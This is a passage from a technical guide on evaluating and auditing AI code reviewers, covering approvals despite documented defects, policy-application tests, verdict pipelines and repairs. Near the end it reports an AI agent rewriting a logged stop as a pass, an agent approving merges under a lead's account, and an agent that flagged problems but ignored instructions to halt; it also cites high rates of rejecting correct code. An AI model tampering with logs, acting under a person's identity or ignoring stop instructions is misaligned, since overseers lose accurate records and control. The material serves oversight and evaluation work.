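Research on AI reviewers of scientific papers addresses the related question of whether the overall judgement follows from the criticisms. *PRISM* (Phan Phuoc Loc, Huynh La Viet and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI systems with human reviewers on 600 machine-learning papers. The AI reviews were often as good as the human ones or better on single measures. For example, one system found 64% of the critical flaws, compared with 31% for the human reviewers. But several measures of the human reviews differed significantly between accepted and rejected papers, while among the AI systems only one measure of one system's reviews did.

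This is weak evidence that the AI reviewers reached the wrong verdicts. PRISM scores the text of a review and doesn't use any rating the reviewer gave. The human reviews also had an advantage, because the conferences had used them to decide which papers to accept.

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 rate 300 papers submitted to one conference. All three gave higher ratings to accepted papers than to rejected ones. None of them distinguished papers chosen for talks from those chosen for posters, although the human ratings did. Gemini's ratings were the highest, and its median for rejected papers was 6, the same as the other two models' median for accepted papers. A lean towards approval may therefore depend on the model, so an evaluator should measure it separately for each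 one.

The closest parallel to a documented approval is in *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), which reports that AI reviewers often flagged concerns about a paper's integrity and still scored it high enough for acceptance.

### Findings lost between rounds or agents

A pull request often goes through several rounds of review. On MCR-Bench, the most common apparent cause of a miss was that the reviewer forgot a defect from an earlier round. If the final review no longer mentions the defect, an approval in that round counts as a missed defect, even though an earlier review described it. The evaluator should therefore keep the reviews from every round.

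The model may also remember the defect but believe the author has fixed it. Zheng and colleagues asked models for the current state of each defect and scored the answer only when the model had identified the defect correctly. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the right state about 80% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 71%. Across all the models, 16% of the errors about state described an open defect as resolved. This mistake would give a reviewer a reason to approve a change after describing a defect in it, but MCR-Bench doesn't record verdicts, so nobody has measured how often the mistake leads to approval.

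Findings can also disappear between agents. The unlogged filter that Kwon described is direct evidence of this, but there is no figure for how often it happens. When a finding is lost this way, the review misses the defect. If one agent describes the defect in a comment and another gives the verdict without reading it, the review documents the defect and still approves the change.

### Similar errors by people

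Radiologists make errors of both kinds, and researchers have used eye tracking to tell them apart. As *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes, Kundel and Nodine recorded where radiologists looked as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules. They divided the missed nodules into three groups:

- In a **search error**, the radiologist never looked at the nodule.
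- In a **recognition error**, the radiologist looked at it for less than 600 milliseconds, which Kundel and Nodine took to mean that it had not stood out from the background.
- In a **decision error**, the radiologist looked at it for longer but did not report it.

About 30% of the errors were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors. Getting radiologists to look in more places would therefore have addressed less than a third of the errors.

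The proportions vary with the task. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports that decision errors are the most common kind in chest X-rays, but one study found relatively few in CT scans, and a study of 3D colon images found almost no search errors. The mix of failures in AI code review may likewise depend on the programming language, the kind of defect and the tools available, so proportions measured on Django patches may not hold for another project.

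Gaze time is only an indirect sign of what a radiologist noticed. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* warns that a single cut-off may misclassify errors, because some abnormalities take longer to recognize than others. Similarly, a log of the files an AI reviewer opened can show that the reviewer never had the necessary code, but not that it understood the files it opened. A documented approval is easier to identify than a radiologist's decision error, because the AI reviewer wrote down its finding.

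Human code reviewers also let known problems through. Melo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Charoenwet and colleagues, which found that developers often acknowledge reviewers' security concerns without fixing them. In one case, a reviewer worried that a change would leak sensitive data, but the concern went no further after the developer called the behaviour a deliberate design choice. This may be legitimate if the developer has the authority to accept the risk. An AI reviewer that approves for the same reason needs a policy on whose explanations it may accept.

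### Tests that separate the causes

An evaluator can test a possible cause by changing one part of the review and keeping the rest the same. The first two tests below are mainly for missed defects, and the last two are for documented approvals. Removing the author's description is useful for both kinds of failure.

| Test | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for findings only, without a verdict | The review now describes the defect | Having to give a verdict had limited what the reviewer looked for or reported |
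| | The defect is still absent | The reviewer could not find or recognize it |
| Supply the missing file | The review now describes the defect | The reviewer had lacked the evidence |
| | The defect is still absent | The reviewer had the evidence but did not recognize the defect |
| Remove the author's description | The review now describes the defect | The description had drawn attention away from it |
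| | The review describes the defect as before, but now blocks | The reviewer had accepted the author's explanation |
| | Nothing changes | The description was probably not the cause |
| Ask whether the task requires the behaviour | The reviewer answers no | It judged the defect to be outside the task |
| | The reviewer answers yes | It approved for some other reason |
| Ask for a reproduction | The reviewer reproduces the failure and blocks | It had lacked proof |
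| | The reviewer reproduces the failure and approves | Lack of proof was not the cause |

Every test should be compared with rerunning the original prompt, because verdicts can change between identical runs. Suppose an evaluator takes 30 changes that the reviewer approved despite documenting a defect, and asks it to reproduce each defect. If the reviewer now blocks 20 of the changes, but would have blocked six of those on a rerun of the original prompt, the request accounts for about 14 of the changed verdicts. The evaluator should also run each test on the sound counterparts, because a request that makes the reviewer block those too has only made it stricter.

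An evaluator can ask the reviewer to look at the change again and report only its findings. If it then describes a defect it didn't report before, that doesn't prove it had found the defect in the original review, because it may search harder when it has nothing else to do. Its working notes from the original review, if the evaluator has them, can help show whether it had.

**Supplying the missing file.** For the weather service, the missing file would be the code that passes a user's request to `read_sample`. The evaluator should also try an unrelated file of about the same length, in case any extra material makes the reviewer more careful. When the defect is a check that nobody wrote, there may be no single file to supply, so the evaluator can instead state what is missing, as the researchers did with the 15 omissions, and see whether the reviewer can use the information.

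**Removing the author's description.** The evaluator should remove the author's account of the change but keep the issue, because the reviewer still needs to know what the task was. In the weather service, that means removing the title "Simplify read_sample", which makes the deleted check look like a tidy-up, and any code comments that justify the change. Shen and colleagues plan a study that varies a note from the patch's author, which could provide the first direct figures for Django patches.

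**Asking whether the task requires the behaviour.** It is best to ask the reviewer whether the task requires the behaviour in a new session, with the task and a description of the behaviour but without its earlier verdict, which it may otherwise defend. The evaluator should then compare the answer with the policy label that human labellers gave the case. If the reviewer and the labellers agree that the task doesn't require the behaviour, and the policy doesn't forbid the defect on other grounds, the approval was correct and the test case needs a new label. If the labellers disagree with the reviewer, the reviewer has misread the task.

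**Asking for a reproduction.** For the weather service, the reviewer could request reading number 5,000 from both the original and the changed code and compare the results. If the defect is a missing feature, the test should fail both before and after the patch.

Failing to reproduce a defect is much less informative than reproducing it. In a trial of automatically written tests, *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* found that 82% of the patches that failed such a test were faulty, but only 30% of those that passed were correct. If the reviewer can't reproduce a defect that the evaluator has confirmed, the evaluator can supply a working reproduction and ask for the verdict again.

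An approval may have several causes, so one test will not always be enough. If the reviewer agrees that the task requires the bounds check, reproduces the failure without having seen the author's description, and still approves the change, it has either underrated the severity or leans towards approval in general. Asking it to rate the severity before giving a verdict can help separate these causes. A low rating suggests that it underrated the severity, while a high rating followed by an approval means the reviewer isn't applying the blocking policy to its own assessment.

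## Testing and enforcing the blocking policy on its own

A reviewer that rates a crash as serious but still approves the change has misapplied the blocking policy. An evaluator can isolate that step with a hand-over test, giving the reviewer a confirmed finding and asking only for a verdict. The test assumes that applying a policy is a different skill from finding defects, which is disputable.

### Is applying a policy a separate skill?

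To find the fault in the weather service, a reviewer has to work out what the code does when a request specifies a position past the end of the array. The answer is the same for every team. To decide whether to block the change, the reviewer takes that answer as given and asks whether the change caused the fault (scope), how much harm the fault can do (severity), whether the evidence is strong enough to justify a block (certainty), and whether the policy exempts this kind of code.

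Whether a defect should block a change depends partly on the policy, so studying the code more closely can't fully settle it. The missing range check must block a change to a public service, but it may pass in a prototype whose policy allows crashes. A good verdict also doesn't require skill at finding defects. A release manager who can't read C could apply the weather team's policy to a clear description of the fault.

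Legal training makes a similar distinction. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes a benchmark that tests issue-spotting (recognizing that a set of facts raises a legal question) separately from rule-application (explaining how a given rule applies to the facts).

Language models can also get the facts right and then apply the rule incorrectly. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) had models check counselling dialogues against written criteria. One criterion, in Korean, was that the counsellor does not finish the final turn without summarizing. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counsellor had summarized, but ruled that the counsellor had violated the criterion.

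In a related study of code review, *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) asked four AI reviewers to estimate the probability that a patch would fail its tests. GPT-5.5 gave the most accurate estimates when it saw no policy. But under a policy that penalized accepting a bad patch ten times as heavily as rejecting a good one, its decisions incurred the highest penalty of the four.

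The opposing view is that a reviewer that misjudges severity hasn't fully understood the defect. If it calls the missing range check a nit, perhaps it hasn't realized that `i` comes from users' requests. Understanding a defect includes knowing who can trigger it and what happens next, so a deeper analysis would correct the verdict too. Consistent with this view, Shen and colleagues suggest that more effort may reduce wrong approvals partly by changing the reviewer's decision about what matters, and not only by finding more defects, but they can't separate the two effects with their data.

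Kudum and colleagues also found that the two skills are not fully separate in practice. When they replaced an equal-cost policy with the ten-to-one policy, the reviewers' estimates of the probability of failure changed by 14 to 17 percentage points on average, although the patch and the evidence were the same. For three of the four reviewers, this change was larger than the variation between identical runs.

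An experiment could test which of the two views is right. The evaluator would take changes that a reviewer approved after describing a blocking defect, and ask the reviewer for a new verdict on two versions of each finding. One would be the reviewer's own description, and the other would add every fact the policy depends on, such as the source of `i`. If the reviewer approves with its own description but blocks with the complete one, it lacked a fact, and the opposing view is right about that case. If it approves with both, a better understanding of the defect would not have helped.

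Comparing many reviewers would also help, because if those that find the most defects always apply policies best, distinguishing the two skills has little practical use. None of the code-review studies discussed so far made either comparison, so the case for treating policy application as a separate skill relies on the logical argument and on indirect evidence.

### What goes into a hand-over test

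The evaluator gives the reviewer a finding, the complete policy, and the facts about the change that the policy depends on. The finding describes the trigger, the effect and the evidence. The evaluator also states that the finding is accurate and that the change has no other problems. The reviewer returns "approve" or "block" and names the rule it relied on.

The evaluator should leave out the code, because a reviewer that can read it may search it again and base its verdict on something other than the documented defect. The evaluator should also leave out severity labels, since a label such as "critical" would reveal the expected verdict.

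A reviewer may need facts from outside the code to judge how serious a defect is. In an example from Anthropic, a panel on an insurer's website fetches data every time it redraws. The project's plan requires the panel to store the data because an older system behind it allows only 50 requests a second, so the review rates the defect Important. A reviewer without the plan might reasonably see only a minor inefficiency.

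In a similar test, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models to approve or deny refund requests and insurance claims. As described in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, each model received a written policy, a sheet of verified facts and three past cases that closely resembled the request. Changing the recorded decisions in those cases from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by about 30 to 55 percentage points in three models, on policies written for the study. The researchers chose requests that were close calls for one of the models, so the effect may be smaller on clear ones. Even so, an evaluator should present each case in a new session, where the reviewer can't see its earlier verdicts.

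The reviewer should also receive the whole policy, even if only one rule matters to the case. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, had six models judge 500 conversations against 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's Model Spec, with each rule shown alone and as part of the full set. Depending on the model, judgments differed significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, and the model was almost always more lenient when it saw the full set. In one conversation, an AI assistant recommended melatonin for a ten-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against regulated advice when it saw that rule alone, but found no violation when it saw all 57.

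A reviewer could therefore pass when tested on one rule at a time and still fail when given the whole policy it uses in practice. If it fails with the whole policy, the evaluator can repeat the case with only the relevant rule to see whether the other rules caused the error.

### Pairs that differ in one fact

Like a test of full reviews, a hand-over test needs a control for reviewers that block everything. The evaluator can build pairs of cases that are identical except for one fact on which the verdict depends. Suppose the weather team expands its policy to four rules:

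1. Block a change if it lets a user's request crash the service or produce wrong data.
2. Note faults that were there before the change, but don't block for them.
3. Block only if someone has reproduced the failure or traced it through the code.
4. Allow a faulty feature to merge if it is switched off, unless any customer has it switched on.

Each row of the table is one pair.

| What the pair tests | Must block | May pass |
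|---|---|---|
| Scope | The change deletes the range check | The range check was already missing |
| Severity | A position past the end crashes the service | A position past the end adds a needless line to a log |
| Certainty | A request for reading 5,000 crashed a test copy of the service | The reviewer suspects a crash but has neither reproduced nor traced it |
| Exceptions | The feature is off by default, but one customer has it on | The feature is off for everyone |

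The pairs on certainty need one change to the usual procedure. Half of them contain a suspicion that nobody has confirmed, so the evaluator confirms only that the case describes the evidence accurately.

A pair counts as correct only if the reviewer gets both verdicts right. A reviewer that always blocks gets half the verdicts right but no pairs, and one that guesses at random gets about a quarter of the pairs.

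Rules with an exception to an exception, like the team's rule about switched-off features, need several pairs. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), whose company is developing a rule engine for these decisions, tested such rules in *Confidently Wrong* with all the facts supplied. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 decided 61 of 68 cases correctly under an invented law on spacecraft certification. It failed the other seven in all 70 repeat runs. A prompt designed to correct the errors reduced wrong refusals from seven to four but introduced 20 wrong approvals. By April, the model was answering most of the failed cases correctly, so an evaluator should repeat the test from time to time, even if the model's name hasn't changed.

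Two people should label every case before the test, because policies are often less clear than they seem. Shen and colleagues report that two language models coding the false alarms in the Django study agreed only slightly better than chance on whether a complaint went beyond the objective of the change (kappa 0.20). If the labellers disagree, the team should clarify the policy before the evaluator uses the case.

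A rule's wording can also conflict with its purpose. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) gives the example of a no-shoes rule meant to keep an apartment's floor clean. A visitor in brand-new shoes breaks the rule's wording but does not defeat its purpose. A case like this is a fair test only if the team has decided whether the wording or the purpose should prevail.

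Finally, the evaluator should vary the policy itself. Rewording a rule without changing its meaning should not affect the verdicts, and making the rule stricter or more lenient should shift them in the expected direction. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, ran both checks on four small models that judged whether AI agents had acted safely. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of the verdicts, nearly all in the expected direction, so the models were responding to the policy's content. But rewording the policy changed up to 9.1% of the verdicts, beyond the normal variation between runs. For three of the four models, the most disruptive rewording was moving the exceptions to the front.

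Han and Kim found a similar weakness. Across six low-cost models with little or no reasoning, verdicts differed between two criteria with the same meaning in 11% to 15% of cases. For Claude Opus 5.5, which did reason, the figure was at most 3.5%, excluding missing answers.

### A worked example with 40 pairs

Suppose an evaluator builds ten pairs for each of the four questions and gives all 80 cases to an invented reviewer, Hazel. In an earlier test on ordinary code changes, Hazel described 90% of the target defects. It now gets these results:

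| What the pairs test | Both verdicts right | Approved both | Blocked both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Severity | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Certainty | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Exceptions | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| All 40 pairs | 23 | 15 | 2 |

Hazel gives the right verdict in 63 of the 80 cases (79%) but gets only 23 of the 40 pairs right (58%). The difference arises because it approves both cases in 15 pairs, so one verdict in each is correct without any sign that Hazel detected the deciding fact. Most of these pairs test severity or exceptions. Hazel is good at finding defects but poor at applying the policy, so searching for longer would probably help little.

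The 95% Wilson interval for Hazel's pair score runs from 42% to 71%. For the four correct pairs out of ten on severity, it runs from 17% to 69%. The evaluator can use ten pairs to identify a rule that may be causing trouble, but would need more pairs to confirm it. The evaluator should also run each case several times.

Another reviewer, Maple, got 37 of the 40 pairs right but described only 40% of the target defects in the earlier test. Maple applies the policy well once it has a finding, so most of its wrong approvals probably come from missed defects. It may be better at deciding whether another tool's findings should block a change than at reviewing code alone.

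A third reviewer, Rowan, does well on both tests but approves half of the changes in which it describes a must-block defect. It can apply the policy when someone else lays out the facts, so the failure must arise during a full review. Its own descriptions may omit the deciding fact, or it may doubt its findings or accept the author's explanation. The evaluator can check whether the descriptions are complete enough by giving them to Rowan in a new hand-over test.

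### Cloudflare's standards

A hand-over test is easier to build if each rule states whether a breach must stop a change. Cloudflare has more than 60 engineering standards documents, each with an owner responsible for its content. An AI agent extracts the requirements from each document and records the document's status and whether each requirement is a SHOULD or a MUST.

A new standard starts as "approved", which gives teams time to adapt. Once Cloudflare promotes it to "enforced", a breach of a MUST rule can stop a change. For example, under Cloudflare's standard for control-plane services, the software that manages its network, teams MUST document their APIs in the OpenAPI format. The published version of this standard was only "approved", so the reviewer would recommend a correction but not withhold approval over it.

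An evaluator can turn this policy into pairs of test cases by keeping the breach the same and changing SHOULD to MUST, or "approved" to "enforced". Each requirement keeps the same identifier when the document changes, which helps the evaluator find the test cases that need new labels. For some rules about programming languages, Cloudflare doesn't need a language model because an ordinary code checker can detect a breach in milliseconds.

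These rules explain why the AI reviewer withheld approval over only about 7% of the nearly 230,000 violations it flagged. Most of Cloudflare's approvals with comments follow the policy, so counting them doesn't measure failure. The relevant count would be approvals in which the reviewer described a breach of an enforced MUST, which Cloudflare hasn't published. Its totals also don't show how many violations the reviewer matched to the wrong requirement or how many it missed.

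### Who computes the verdict

In the Django study, one model read the code, wrote the findings and gave the verdict. In other systems, a second model or ordinary code gives the verdict.

| What computes the verdict | Example | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewing model | Django reviewers, in the study by Shen and colleagues | Its own reading of the policy |
| A coordinating model | Cloudflare's reviewer | Findings and severity labels from other models |
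| Fixed code that reads severity counts | A team's own script for Claude Code Review | The number of findings labelled Important |
| Fixed code that reads validation results | PRGuard, by Chen and colleagues | Whether a model has confirmed a vulnerability |

**A coordinating model.** Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system in which up to seven specialized reviewers look for problems of different kinds, such as security flaws or breaches of the standards. Each reviewer labels its findings critical, warning or suggestion. A coordinating model then removes duplicates, drops findings it considers speculative or wrong, reassesses severity and chooses a verdict from a table of rules:

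| Findings that remain | Verdict |
|---|---|
| None, or suggestions only | Approve, with comments if needed |
| Some warnings, but no risk to production | Approve with comments |
| Several warnings that suggest a pattern of risk | Withdraw any earlier approval |
| Any critical finding, or a risk to production | Block |

Cloudflare deliberately leans towards approval, so a single warning doesn't block an otherwise clean change. In the first month, about 5% of the findings in the published breakdown were critical and 55% were suggestions. The coordinator still has to decide what counts as a "pattern of risk" or a "risk to production", so two coordinators could reach different verdicts on the same list of findings.

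A human reviewer can also override the coordinator and force an approval by commenting "break glass". This happened 288 times in the first month, in 0.6% of merge requests (Cloudflare's term for pull requests). If a developer replies "won't fix" to a finding, the coordinator treats the finding as resolved. An evaluator should count both kinds of approval separately from failures, because the coordinator was following its instructions.

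The coordinator may also drop a correct finding or keep a false one. *CRJudgeBench* (2026) tested whether models can recognize false review comments that sound plausible. The best untrained model, GLM-5.3, identified only 27 of 130. A coordinator with the same weakness would let many false comments affect the verdict.

The GitHub check from Claude Code Review, Anthropic's review service, always ends as "neutral", but the last line of its report gives the number of findings at each severity level in machine-readable form. A team can write a short script that reads those counts and blocks the change if there are any Important findings.

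The team defines "Important" in `REVIEW.md`, which effectively makes that file part of the blocking policy. By default, the service labels breaches of a project's general instructions as nits, so the script would let them pass unless the team changed the definition. The script must also handle reviews that fail or time out. These also end as "neutral" but have no findings, so a poorly written script could treat them as clean reviews.

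In PRGuard, the security reviewer built by Chen and colleagues, a fixed rule written in code sets the verdict. One stage proposes possible vulnerabilities, and another checks each of them against the code under review. The checking stage marks a vulnerability as validated if the evidence supports every step of the attack, downgraded if a necessary step remains unproven or the problem isn't really about security, and rejected if the evidence contradicts it or gives it no support. The rule blocks the change if any vulnerability is validated, comments if none is validated but at least one is downgraded, and approves otherwise. A model writes the review only after the verdict is set, and the verdict stands even if the review implies a different one.

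A script that computes the verdict from the severity labels ensures that the two agree, but it can't ensure that the labels are right. If Claude Code Review labels the out-of-bounds read a nit, the script will count no Important findings and let the change through. PRGuard had the same limit in validation. With GPT-5.5, it described all 37 reversed fixes but blocked only 26.

Models may already be fairly consistent at turning their individual judgements into a verdict, which would limit what fixed code can add. When Liao and colleagues required models to judge every rule before giving an overall verdict, the verdict almost always agreed with the individual judgements, which were themselves lenient.

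Kudum and colleagues found much the same in code review. If accepting a bad patch is penalized ten times as heavily as rejecting a good one, the reviewer should reject any patch whose probability of failure is at least 1/(10 + 1), or about 9%. The prompt stated this threshold, and three of the four reviewers followed it in 88% to 98% of their decisions. Even so, all four did worse than if they had rejected every patch. With one good patch and one bad patch for each task, rejecting both would have given a penalty of 1 point per task, while the reviewers' decisions gave penalties of 1.4 to 3.7 points. When code applied the threshold to the reviewers' probability estimates, the penalties fell only slightly, to between 1.2 and 3.5 points.

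The cost fell much further, to between 1.0 and 1.1, when the code used estimates the reviewers made under the equal-cost policy. This suggests that it is better to ask reviewers for the risk before mentioning a strict policy. But the code accepted at most 2.25% of the patches, so it avoided bad patches mainly by rejecting almost everything. The reviewers' estimates were not accurate enough to pick out the good patches under such a strict policy.

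If fixed code computes the verdict, the evaluator should use the hand-over test to ask the model for the label that the code reads. For Claude Code Review, the evaluator would give the model a confirmed finding and the team's `REVIEW.md` and ask whether the finding is Important. For PRGuard, the evaluator would give the model a possible vulnerability and the relevant code and ask whether the evidence validates the vulnerability.

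## Choosing a repair and auditing a reviewer in use

Repairs for missed defects improve the reviewer's search, while repairs for approvals despite a documented defect change how the reviewer turns its findings into a verdict. Researchers have at least partly tested most repairs of the first kind, but few of the second.

| Failure | Repair | Evidence from code review |
|---|---|---|
| Missed defect | A prompt that asks for a wider search | Tested; reviewers found more known bugs |
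| | More reasoning effort | Tested; helps, sometimes at a high cost |
| | More project context | Tested only together with other changes |
| | Running tests | Tested with official test results, which a live review usually lacks |
| | A different second reviewer | Calculated from separate reviews |
| Documented approval | A clearer policy | Follows from the diagnosis |
| | A written disposition for every finding | Follows from the diagnosis |
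| | Escalation of unresolved concerns | Follows from the diagnosis |
| | A verdict computed from the findings | Tested in part; the gain was small when reviewers misjudged the risk |

### Repairs for missed defects

A new prompt is the cheapest repair to try. On CRBugBench, the benchmark of real bugs, Yang and colleagues replaced a prompt that asked only for important findings with one that encouraged a more comprehensive review. The new prompt improved detection by up to 5.8% and increased the cost by 10%. Using several agents improved detection by 4.7% but cost more than five times as much. Increasing the effort of a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, raised its detection rate from 36% to 57% at 23 times the cost. Every change in the benchmark contains a bug, so these tests can't show whether the repairs cause more false alarms.

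Missing context is a likely cause of misses in private code. The same reviewers did up to 25.5% worse on two large company repositories, where only 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the public projects. This difference in visibility explained about a fifth of the drop in performance. Yang and colleagues recommend giving reviewers more knowledge of the project, but they inferred this from the pattern of misses. Running code is also underused. Even the best model did so in fewer than a tenth of its turns.

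A second reviewer helps only if it catches defects the first one misses. In the Django study by Shen and colleagues, Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the 55 faulty patches and Haiku at high effort rejected 27, with 22 rejected by both. A rule that blocks a patch when either model rejects it would have blocked 34 of the faulty patches. It would also have blocked between four and six of the 35 sound patches, compared with two for Opus alone.

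The second reviewer should work without seeing the first one's conclusions. Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best AI reviewer would together catch 82.1% of the bugs, compared with 71.9% for the AI alone, but those people had never read the AI's reviews. Yang and colleagues also cite a controlled experiment in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems but did not increase the number of serious problems they found.

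Praise for the first reviewer could also do harm. In *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an AI reviewer checked business briefs drafted by another model, each with nine figures. When the prompt gave the drafter's true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When the prompt gave a tenth of that rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of the briefs.

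### Repairs for documented approvals

A clearer policy is a suitable repair when a reviewer misjudges scope or severity. The weather team could add a rule that any crash a user's request can trigger blocks the change, even if the change is described as only tidying the code. To check whether the rule works, the team could run the same hand-over test before and after adding it.

A *disposition* is a written decision on what happens to a finding. The team could allow four:

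- the author has fixed the problem, in a named revision;
- a named rule allows the problem to pass;
- evidence shows that the finding is wrong;
- a named person will decide.

Under this rule, "You could validate `i` in a follow-up" would not justify approval. The reviewer would have to cite a rule that allows approval despite the crash, and the weather team has none. A model might still write a convincing but mistaken justification, so the team should test this repair before relying on it.

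Ordinary software should enforce the rule by refusing to merge a change while any finding lacks a disposition. Writing a finding down doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) describes an example from a book revision in which AI agents worked under written controls. During four separate tasks, one agent noted that a chapter's text never referred to two of its figures. A coordinating agent copied the note into the log each time, but nobody acted until the human authors noticed the problem themselves.

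Escalation suits concerns that the reviewer can't settle, such as whether another service already validates `i`, but it takes time from people who may have little to spare. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and found that using AI for review was not associated with less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. A team might therefore escalate only concerns that would block the change if true.

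The escalated concern also has to reach a person. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a financial software startup where the only approval for 71 of 263 merges came from an AI agent using the technical lead's account. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals by the lead. Neither GitHub nor the team kept a record of which decisions the lead had made personally.

Computing the verdict from the findings helps only if the reviewer has judged those findings correctly.

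### What tightening costs

Any of these repairs can make a reviewer stricter without making it more accurate. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Haolin Jin and Huaming Chen measured how prompt wording alone affects strictness. They paired a correct program with a buggy one for each of more than 700 short programming tasks from three benchmarks. Five models from 2024 and 2025 then judged, without running the code, whether each program met its description.

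Jin and Chen used three prompts. One asked only for a yes or no, and another also asked for an explanation. The full prompt told the model to explain any "no" and supply corrected code. These are the error rates on MBPP, the largest of the three benchmarks:

| Model | Correct code rejected, verdict only | With explanation | Full prompt | Buggy code accepted, verdict only | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
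| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% | 3.7% | Near 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% | 10.3% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% | 6.6% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% | 5.3% | 4.3% |

With the verdict-only prompt, GPT-4o accepted 19 buggy programs and rejected 184 correct ones. The full prompt removed nearly all of the 19 wrong acceptances but raised the wrong rejections to 451. A team that switched to the full prompt would have had about 14 extra false alarms for each additional bug it stopped.

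The full prompt raised the false alarm rate of every model on every benchmark, compared with asking for the verdict alone. Asking only for an explanation had mixed effects. On MBPP, it led Mistral to reject fewer correct programs and accept more buggy ones.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code. Of these, 48% were broad claims of faulty logic, often without a checkable example, and another 14% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task. A disposition rule might discourage both kinds of claim by requiring the reviewer to give an input that triggers the fault and cite the requirement it violates.

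An explanation can also contradict the verdict. GPT-4o, acting as a grader, found 147 such contradictions in Gemini's answers, and in 88% of them Gemini had accepted the program while describing a fault in it. Asking a reviewer to explain itself therefore does not eliminate documented approvals. In most of GPT-4o's own contradictions, it rejected the program and then explained that the code was correct.

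Jin and Chen also tested a remedy for the false alarms. When a model rejected a program and supplied a correction, software ran both versions against tests. It overturned the rejection if both versions passed and behaved alike, or if only the original passed. GPT-4o's false alarm rate on MBPP fell from 88.7% to 40.0%, while the share of buggy code it accepted rose from zero to 0.4%. But the software relied on the benchmark's reference tests, and a team reviewing new code seldom has tests that good.

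These effects may differ in size for current reviewers, because the programs were short and self-contained and the models were older and couldn't run code. The Django reviewers could run code, and none rejected more than 20% of the sound patches at any effort setting. A team that tightens its prompt or policy should still rerun the sound counterparts from its test set as well as the faulty changes.

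### Why developers' responses can't serve as an answer key

A test set can't show how a reviewer performs on a team's daily work. Chen and colleagues point out that in daily work, nobody has defined the target defect in advance. Developers' responses to the reviewer's comments may seem to provide the correct answers.

In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied 31,073 CodeRabbit comments that developers had replied to. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%. Of the rejected comments, 43.3% described a problem that didn't exist, while 42.0% were valid but conflicted with a deliberate trade-off or the developer's preference. For example, one developer declined to add error handling because the code was a prototype. Whether that was acceptable depends on the team's policy, so a rejection doesn't show that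 the reviewer was wrong.

These figures cover only the 9% of CodeRabbit's comments that developers replied to, and they end in September 2025. Developers may have fixed some problems without replying, so the acceptance rate for all comments could be higher.

GitHub also lets developers mark a comment as resolved. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) reports that they did so for 72.9% of Copilot's comments, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. A developer may mark a comment as resolved without changing the code, or may consider it and leave it unmarked. In the 470 discussions of unresolved comments that the researchers read, developers accepted the suggestion in 114 and saw value in it but postponed it in another 25. Those 25 would be worth an auditor's time, because the code may have merged with a known fault.

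### What an audit trail can reveal

Detailed logs are not enough to answer these questions either. Abdo and Brom had unusually full records of nine pieces of work, including software, books and a research paper. An AI reviewer checked documents such as specifications and task lists for defects on fixed lists. Its 111 surviving reports contain 508 findings, 75 of them blocking. Abdo and Brom could not say how many findings were correct or how many defects the reviewer missed, because they had no independent list of the real defects.

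Repeating a review doesn't establish whether the first one missed a problem if the work has changed since. Six repeat reviews reported blocking problems after an earlier report had listed none, but the agents had revised the documents in between, so the problems may have been new.

The logs were more useful for showing what happened after a warning. The coordinating agent separately checked for changed files that no task had declared, and had instructions to stop work if it found any. It flagged such files in 11 of 247 checks but stopped work only four times.

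In one case the agent logged a stop and, seconds later, ran a script to rewrite the entry as a pass. The script changed the wrong row, so the original entry survived. If it had worked, the log would have shown an ordinary pass. An auditor can therefore trust a log more if separate software writes it and the agent can't edit it.

A code review's audit trail can show that the reviewer described a crash before approving the change. Someone still has to check the code and the policy to find out whether the crash was real and should have blocked the merge.

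### Auditing 1,000 approvals

Suppose the weather team's reviewer approves 1,000 changes in three months. The team saves each review with the approved revision and the policy in force at the time, and includes any approvals that agents submitted through people's accounts. It also checks that each approved revision is the one that merged. Manji shows how to do this from GitHub's records.

A language model then lists the 80 approvals whose reviews name a specific functional concern. The other 920 are *silent*, meaning their reviews name no such concern, although they may comment on style.

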